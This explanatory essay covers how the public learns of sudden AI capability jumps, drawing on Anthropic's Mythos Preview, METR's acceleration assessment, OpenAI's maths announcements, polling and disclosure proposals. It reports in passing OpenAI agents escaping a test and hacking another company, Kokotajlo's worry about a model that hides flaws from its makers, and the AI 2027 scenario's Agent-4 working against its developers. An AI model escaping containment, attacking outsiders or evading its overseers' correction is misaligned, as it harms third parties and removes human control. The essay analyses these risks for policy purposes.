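# Public awareness and disclosure when AI capabilities jump

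## What is a sudden capability jump, and who learns of it first?

When a company finishes training a large AI model, its own engineers use it first, and customers may get it some weeks or months later. Outsiders usually lose little by waiting, but the delay matters more when the new model can do a great deal that the previous one could not. Governments, security teams and employers then keep planning around a level of AI capability that the developer already knows is out of date.

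A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the time others have to respond. For a hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software, an improvement in automated hacking would be a nuisance if it arrived over three years but an emergency if it arrived over one weekend.

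Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. The gap can be measured in time (how long the public waits) or in capability (how far behind the public's best model is).

Disclosure means telling outsiders a fact about a model, such as its existence, its test scores, or what went wrong when staff tried it. Access means letting outsiders use the model. A developer can publish detailed test results without releasing the model, or sell access while publishing almost nothing. In a limited release, selected outside organisations can use the model but the public cannot. Publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces, goes further than giving access, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model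 indefinitely without the developer's permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, draws these distinctions in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, scientists to be able to study them, and terrorists never to get the weights.

### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through most of these stages in a few months. The early dates come from its *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

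The people training the model learned first, when early signs during training suggested it would have very strong general capabilities. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review the model's behavior before letting the wider company use an early version. The concern at that point was that a capable model with access to Anthropic's internal infrastructure could damage that infrastructure.

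The model passed the review, and on February 24, 2026 Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version. Outsiders could read the company's February risk report, but the most capable model in it was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks.

Testing showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, who examined it for cyber risk, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment. Some of these testers were government organisations, so a few officials knew about the model before the public did.

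The public learned of Mythos Preview on April 7, exactly six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic published the system card and announced a limited release, Project Glasswing, under which organisations that maintain important software could use the model only for cyber defence. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. The company said that it had chosen to hold the model back and that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to do so.

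A public release came in June, but of a different model. The next system card (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with Fable 5 as the public version. The US government placed export controls on Fable, which delayed its deployment, and for a time the public lost access to the model again. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after February 24, the AI Futures Project still counted Mythos as withheld. It does not count a limited release as public because it thinks such a release misses most of the benefits of letting everyone use the model.

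Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after its first internal use, and a comparable public model debuted about three and a half months after that first use. Mythos Preview itself was still not publicly available after the June releases. The six-week delay is the relevant one for a government that wants warning, while the longer wait for access is relevant to a company that wants to check its own code with the best available tool.

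### How large is the gap?

In the same essay, Kokotajlo guessed, without data, that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. The essay had sat in his drafts for a year before he posted it. His guess is about the delay before announcement, not release. By that measure Anthropic was fairly quick with Mythos Preview, taking six weeks plus however long the capability had existed during training.

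METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, published better evidence on November 5, 2026. Anthropic had let METR's researchers look at internal data from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers several models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If Model 2 was first made public on November 5, it had existed for about three to four months by then, which fits Kokotajlo's range. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released, so keeping models internal is not new.

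METR's chart of public and internal models can also be used to measure the gap in capability. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated this gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. He found that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Accounting for the period when Fable was unavailable raises the average to 5.4 points.

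Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, estimates recent progress at about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's version uses roughly the same scale, 5 points is four months of progress at that pace, or about two months at nearly double the pace. One blogger calculated the 5-point average from a published chart for one company, using a period that starts just as Mythos Preview appeared inside Anthropic and the gap widened. Starting earlier would probably give a smaller average.

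Comparing the models that AI companies and the public have also leaves out how much computing power each side can use to run them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting on the METR report, as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power of an ordinary user. He plainly meant that as a loose figure, but even if the real ratio is much smaller, a company could release its best model to the public and still get far more out of it than the public would.

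OpenAI has repeatedly announced a capability before releasing the model that has it, most visibly in mathematics. In July 2025 it claimed that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. One blogger pointed out in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model was not on OpenAI's site, that it was not the upcoming GPT-5, and that the company had given few details anyone could verify. In February 2026 OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions*, an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May it shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which it came across while evaluating an unreleased model.

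Around the start of August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said the results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and that it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so the public heard of the capability about a month before the model's release.

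The largest such announcement followed on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Seven weeks later, the model was apparently still unreleased. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays her reporting, says that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the proofs of hundreds of problems. It adds that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far more capable than their public ones.

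The 722 manuscripts are close to a pure case of disclosure without access. Mathematicians can check the proofs for mistakes, but OpenAI chose which outputs to show. Members of the public cannot test the model on their own problems to learn how often it fails, or whether the ability behind the proofs carries over to writing malicious code. A large set of correct proofs is strong evidence that the model can do mathematics, but rather weak evidence about everything else.

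### Two ways to get a jump

A jump can come from faster progress or from slower release, and to somebody outside the company the two look much the same.

The most discussed cause of faster progress is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to research and engineer better AI systems. A developer trains a model and uses it to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this saves the researchers time, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and can take over more of the work on the one after that. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model designs and builds its successor with no human involvement.

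The loop runs on internal deployment and needs no outside customers, so its speed depends on the best internal model. The public model may be a generation or more behind. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished three training runs that METR thought worth listing separately. At that rate, a delay of a few months can span several training runs.

Some proposals address this loop directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), who reports the idea in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days during the wait. Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research.

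The other cause is the calendar. Suppose capability inside a company rises steadily by *r* points a year and the public gets each model *d* years late. Then the public is always behind by

hidden capability = *r* × *d*

If the delay *d* stays constant, the public sees the same steady progress as the company, only later. The public sees a sudden jump when the company stops releasing for a while and then releases the accumulated improvements all at once.

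At the rate of 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer that releases nothing for six months hides 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points of progress. This is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024, 142.3 points) and GPT-5 (August 2025, 150 points), based on the values in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. People inside the company see gradual progress from six months of ordinary work, while everyone else sees a 7.5-point jump on the day of release.

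If AI R&D automation tripled the pace to 45 points a year, the public would be unaware of 22.5 points of progress over the same six months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8, so that is nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released almost two and a half years apart.

| Delay before the public gets the model | Points hidden at 15 a year | Points hidden at 30 a year | Points hidden at 45 a year |
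|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 9 months | 11.25 | 22.5 | 33.75 |

The tripling is hypothetical and slightly simplified, because a real speed-up would probably build gradually. If the pace climbed evenly from 15 to 45 points a year over the six months, it would average 30 points a year, and the delay would hide 15 points.

The delay also hides the change of pace, which may be worse. With a constant six-month lag, public models keep improving at the old rate for six months after the pace of internal progress triples. An analyst who fits a line to every public model during that time will conclude that the pace has not changed.

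A mild version of this seems to have happened in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the internal models in METR's data make it untenable to claim that there was one step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, though someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue this. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR included the newer unreleased models and got 1.9. The difference is small, but it comes entirely from models that outsiders could not test.

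### Is progress speeding up now?

There is decent evidence for roughly a doubling at one company, on one kind of task, but no good evidence for a tripling.

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and internal records, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so the tripling in the example is at the very top of its range. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.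 Anthropic's staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's position had moved in the same direction over the year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI R&D automation at "compressing two years of progress into one". In the April system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the staff survey it relied on was small and coarse.

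*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that by August, Anthropic was reporting publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR also saw a private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was slightly under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. The public statement was defensible, but a reader of the private version would have had a different idea of how close the threshold was.

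People who follow the subject closely were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If specialists without inside data were that far off, legislators and employers had little chance of anticipating the jump.

Other evidence on the same side is weaker or concerns something slightly different. Anthropic employees with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight because the answers came from informal Slack polls and measured individual speed rather than the company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021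 to 2024. He finds that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about the code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of industry-wide acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports faster progress but does not show that AI R&D automation caused it.

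The best counterargument comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looks at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in-house. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts or extrapolations from METR's benchmark charts would predict. Real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks whose answers a machine can mark right or wrong.

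METR concedes much of this. Its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released the kind of detail that OpenAI has. METR and Naam could easily both be right. Models may be improving twice as fast on well-specified problems while the messy parts of research hold back overall progress. In that case, the first jump to prepare for is in fields where success is easy to check, such as mathematics and software exploits.

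Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the public evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up in the coming weeks.

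## How could a breakthrough catch the public unprepared?

Preparing for a new capability takes time, and urgency can speed it up only so much. A hospital has to keep treating patients while it repairs its software, and a parliament has to draft a law before it can vote on one. Warning time is the interval between the day outsiders learn that a dangerous capability is coming and the day somebody could use it against them. If that interval is shorter than the time they need to prepare, outsiders are still drafting and repairing when the capability arrives, and the important decisions fall to the people who knew earlier, usually the developer and a few officials.

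The public gets less warning when AI progress speeds up or when developers disclose new capabilities later. These effects add up, so a delay in disclosure that did little harm when progress was slower can become too long.

### A hospital with six months of work to do

Patching software, or repairing its flaws, can take months. Suppose the makers of a hospital's software need one month to find and fix the flaws that an AI model could exploit. The hospital then needs another month to check that the fixes do not disrupt its medical equipment, and four more to install them department by department. These figures are illustrative, and some hospitals would need longer. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said defenders will need to move quickly, especially on older systems that are difficult to patch.

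Suppose also that the hospital starts work when it hears of a model that helps experts find serious flaws. A model that can break in without an expert is 7.5 points higher on Epoch's index, and the leading developer gains *r* points a year. Outsiders hear of each model *d* months after it exists. Attackers can use a model of that level *e* months after it exists, because the developer has released it, a thief has stolen it, or a rival has released something similar. The hospital's warning, in months, is

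warning time = 12 × 7.5 / *r* + *e* − *d*

If *e* is four months, the result depends heavily on when the developer speaks:

| Pace of progress | Warning if the developer discloses at once | Warning if it discloses only on release, after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 10 months | 6 months |
| 30 points a year | 7 months | 3 months |
| 45 points a year | 6 months | 2 months |

Immediate disclosure leaves just enough time for six months of patching if progress runs at triple the ordinary pace, while disclosure on release leaves enough time only at the ordinary pace. A tripling may not happen, but METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about whether progress would more than triple if AI matched top human researchers at AI R&D by 2027.

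Withholding a model from the public gives a hospital more time to prepare for attacks that use it (the *e* in the formula), but the hospital can use that time only if it knows about the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a comparable public model followed in June, so outsiders had about two months' warning. They would have had none if Anthropic had kept quiet until June. Two months would be enough for the hypothetical hospital to finish fixing and testing, but not installation.

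The example is too favorable to developers in two ways. Rivals may speed up too, in which case attackers would wait less than four months. An internal model can also do damage without being released, so *e* is zero for accidents like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into another company.

Lawmaking takes much longer than patching. The European Union presented its AI Act in 2021 and was still finalizing it in 2023 and 2024. Powerful chatbots appeared partway through, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, according to ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025). OpenAI's Deep Research tool drafted that report and a human editor reviewed it, so its broader conclusions deserve some caution. It still makes the reasonable general point that consultation,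 the usual way to make rules for a new technology, relies on the technology changing fairly little in the meantime.

Altman made a similar case for early debate in April 2026, saying that the public and its leaders are more likely to decide well if they have more time to discuss an idea first. He compared the mood inside OpenAI to the first weeks of the pandemic, when some of its researchers believed a major change was imminent and most people had not yet taken it in. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, put the point more strongly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes them calling deliberative regulation "simply impossible" while the public and many experts have no idea what companies are building.

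### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to the most extreme breakthrough, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that a company that built AGI would by default keep it secret for some months. He also expects that its leaders would then try to keep it secret for longer, while using it to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

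He gives several reasons why the project's leaders would want to keep it secret. They would fear a public backlash and a harder race from competitors trying to catch up. Privately, they might also worry that somebody would shut them down. Secrecy would be easier than in earlier technology projects because AI systems would do much of the work, so fewer people would need to know. He thinks the leaders would tell the White House, partly out of self-interest. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

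A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, with little time and under pressure to conclude that it was. Kokotajlo's main worry is a flaw that leads the system to stop its makers from noticing and fixing it. Most flaws might be harmless, but once the system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, one flaw of this kind could be catastrophic. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

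That estimate is more about access to the model than disclosure. Outside scientists could criticise a published safety case, but they would have to study the model itself to look for a hidden flaw. What happened in 2026 was also less closed than the argument describes. Outside organisations tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, and METR spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic chose those outsiders and decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read.

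Kokotajlo would worry even if the system did exactly what the few dozen people wanted, because they would have extraordinary power over everyone else. They could use the system to take over the government. More mundanely, they might ask it how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way. He used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks that even good people would be tempted, and that a public that knew what was happening would be harder to overpower.

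His main analogy is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. It hid from Congress, partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, so they did calculations, argued for a while and decided that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects decisions just as grave in an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. And the secrecy failed against the Soviet Union: Stalin, he writes, knew more about the project than Congress did. He expects China's government to find out about a secret AGI project too, so that secrecy would mainly keep the American public in the dark. (He also thinks that rivals would race about as hard either way.)

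The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits the motives better than the method. The project had government money and no customers, whereas AI companies have products to sell and investors to impress. OpenAI has advertised mathematics done by models nobody else could use, and Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview after six weeks. So far companies have mostly announced their breakthroughs and withheld the details. Kokotajlo's prediction concerns a later stage, when the fear of a shutdown would be much stronger, and there is no direct evidence about that stage yet. He says he is not confident in the prediction.

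### AI 2027 and a public that is months behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns these fears into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his four co-authors present it as their best guess at the time, with great uncertainty about everything after 2026.

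In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release a model called Agent-2. It cites the danger, but it also wants to concentrate on using the model for research. The only people who know what the model can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies, who help steal it in February. By May OpenBrain has a much better model, Agent-3, and the president has seen an early version. Most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because so few have used the newest systems and partly because the claims sound like science fiction. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute hears nothing.

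The public catches up a little in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3. In September the company builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks the *New York Times* a memo warning that the model may be working against its makers. Congress sends out subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House, already nervous about the pace of progress, sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project.

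The same delay in informing the public hides more progress as research speeds up. The public waits about four months for a version of Agent-3 in the summer, and hears of Agent-4 within a month or so in the autumn. But by September OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week, so four weeks of silence hide about four years of research at the old pace. A one-month deadline for reporting new models that looked strict in January would be nearly useless by the end of the story.

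"AI 2027" is useful because it shows how the public could fall behind without any single outrageous decision, since OpenBrain has a fairly ordinary reason to keep quiet each month. The scenario is not evidence about the real 2027, and its authors have since lengthened their forecasts.

AI Futures Project predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Its *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* defends the figure partly on the ground that AI's scariest capabilities would stay secret. It adds that it is hard for a problem to score high on Gallup's question even when it worries many people, and that climate change had recently scored 1%. In the story, the number reaches 20% after the leak.

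### What Americans know and expect

The public is already worried about AI. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compared five national surveys that recruit people at random. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. The table below shows three of them and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Ipsos row uses figures from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

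| Pollster and dates in 2026 | US adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to September 20 | 1,277 | Is AI having a negative or positive impact on society? | 39% | 11% |
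| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | 42% |

Much of the spread from 39% to 57% comes from the answers each poll offered. Pew lets people choose a middle answer, and 37% did, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer. When Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, nearly everyone chose one or the other.

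People worry about dramatic risks as well as everyday ones. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In reply, 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the same month, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the October Ipsos survey, which used a scale of risk, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Most Americans wanted AI slowed but very few wanted it stopped, according to a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18 reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

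These polls measure worry, and people can worry without knowing what the newest models can do. The public has fairly little direct experience of AI. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI, but only 23% used it regularly, and these users would all normally have been using public models. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month is unlikely to notice that AI can now find flaws in an operating system. Even before Mythos Preview, a slight majority told a Quinnipiac University poll in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

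Forecasts are a better test of whether people expect a jump. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

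The public is gloomier than the experts and expects slower progress. 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive impact on the US over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Someone who worries about job losses but expects them in 2037 can still be surprised if they come in 2028. Most of the public panel are unusually engaged people from earlier studies, weighted to match the population, so the typical American may have thought about the question even less.

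Experts' forecasts were also nearly overtaken. When the survey opened, the best published time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected about three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic staff had already been using an early version of that model for eight weeks when the survey opened.

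Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. *AI 2027* cites doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months since, which would put the eight-hour mark six to ten months away. The public's median forecast would require each doubling to take about eight years, and even the experts' forecast of 2030 implies roughly three years per doubling. Progress on one benchmark may well slow, and most respondents probably answered before seeing the new result, but the eight-hour mark could still arrive years before either group expects.

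### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

The Mythos announcement in April and the summer's security incidents could show whether news of a capability jump changes what people think. The evidence is poor, because none of these surveys isolates the effect of either event.

In January, a Fox News poll found that 59% of people thought AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% on May 9–11, a month after the Mythos announcement. An AP-NORC poll found 64% in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The apparent jump after Mythos, and the decline that followed despite a summer of alarming incidents, could easily be due entirely to differences in the three pollsters' samples and methods.

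Polls that repeat the same question are more useful. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of respondents calling AI's impact on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a change of nearly four points. AI companies also called for a slowdown in September, and 69% of respondents said they had followed news of this, so even a real rise might have little to do with the summer's incidents.

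Public worry about AI was growing before Mythos and continued to grow afterward. The share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports growing concern among young adults. A year of ordinary AI news could explain the recent changes as well as Mythos could.

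Some of the change in public concern about AI follows political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If people were simply reacting to more capable models, concern should have changed in both groups. Politics probably shapes much of how people respond to news about AI, and better disclosure would not change that.

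The public's expectations changed even less than its worry. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20, and superforecasters by 0.39. The public's average rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The second survey began two weeks after the Mythos announcement, so if the news changed the public's view, the effect was small or had not yet appeared.

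### Reasons to worry less

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. If they are right, a sudden advance in the laboratory would change the world gradually, and the public would have plenty of warning. Experts seem to agree about ordinary work, where they expect AI to assist in only 18% of US work hours by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

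The argument that slow adoption gives the public time to prepare is a good one for jobs, because a breakthrough has no effect on them until employers adopt it. It is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that has not adopted it. Slow adoption even makes this problem worse, since the same committees and budgets that delay a hospital's use of AI also delay its security patches. The argument is also weak for AI R&D automation, because the developer is the only organisation that has to adopt the new model, and its staff start using it within weeks.

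Secrets this big may also be hard to keep. *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out that researchers move between AI companies and that non-disclosure agreements "only work so well". Leaks are already happening, as Mills's reporting on unreleased models shows. But gossip between researchers helps rival companies first. The public usually learns only that something worrying exists, without the test results a hospital would need to know which systems to fix. Leaks also depend on how many people know, and Kokotajlo expects that number to shrink as AI systems take over the work. In *AI 2027*, a leak comes nine months after OpenBrain stops releasing its best models.

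People also might not act on a warning. More than 1,000 experts signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in large AI training runs, and the companies carried on. If developers announced every worrying test result, people might stop listening. Since 73% of Americans are already concerned about human survival, another general warning would probably achieve very little. A specific warning to the people responsible can still be useful. For example, the programmers who maintain a web browser can act on a list of its flaws whether or not the public pays attention. In Transformer, Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks companies to disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that people have longer to prepare. Earlier disclosure would help most where someone is already responsible for preparing.

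Early alarm could also produce bad law, as legislators rush to regulate a danger that they misunderstand or that never arrives. Rules can fit badly if the technology changes after drafting starts, as the EU's negotiators found when chatbots appeared and they had to rework their AI Act. But waiting for the crisis is risky too. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas only after the leak, when Agent-4 already controls much of OpenBrain's daily work. Disclosure does not oblige anyone to legislate early. A committee that received test results in January could hold hearings, ask other scientists to check the results and wait for more evidence. If it first learns of them in October, it may have to choose between a hurried law and none.

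## What could developers disclose, when and to whom?

A developer that wants to warn outsiders about a new capability must decide what to tell them, when, and whom to tell. It could reveal only that the capability exists, or add test scores, safeguards or even the methods behind it. It could do so when it first sees the capability, when staff start using the model, on a fixed date each quarter, or on release. It could tell everyone, a regulator, or a few vetted outsiders. These choices are mostly independent, so a company could send a regulator everything on the day of a test and give the public a one-paragraph summary a month later.

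Companies have mostly built their safety policies around testing a model before its public release. In January 2025 METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such tests come too late for powerful AI. Before a model's public release, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue goals nobody intended. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and to publish their policies for disclosing those capabilities.

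### Telling people the fact but not the method

Kokotajlo and Ball proposed an early trigger for disclosure in October 2024, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill they disagreed about. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they set out four measures that both could support. Governments could require each measure by law, or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

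Kokotajlo and Ball's most direct answer to a capability jump is for a developer to tell the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability", as defined in its own safety plan, whether or not it plans to release the model. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, because Kokotajlo and Ball want to protect proprietary details. Outsiders mostly need to know that the capability exists. A hospital preparing for automated break-ins, for example, has to know that a model can carry them out, but it has no use for the training recipe, which a rival AI company would want.

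The developer could stay anonymous by reporting to the US government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which would announce that some frontier developer had reached the capability. People could probably work out which one, since only a handful of companies could have made the advance and their employees talk to each other. But anonymity might still spare the company the worst publicity, and so make it less reluctant to report.

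One weakness of the trigger is that each developer writes its own safety plan. In August 2026, Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up was just under its threshold of 2. With that threshold, a company would have to make a public announcement at 2.1 times its old pace but not at 1.9.

Kokotajlo and Ball also want developers to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic does with its constitution and OpenAI with its model spec. Users could then tell intended behavior from a malfunction. After a jump in capabilities, people would also know what the more capable system was supposed to do, though this disclosure would not warn them of the jump.

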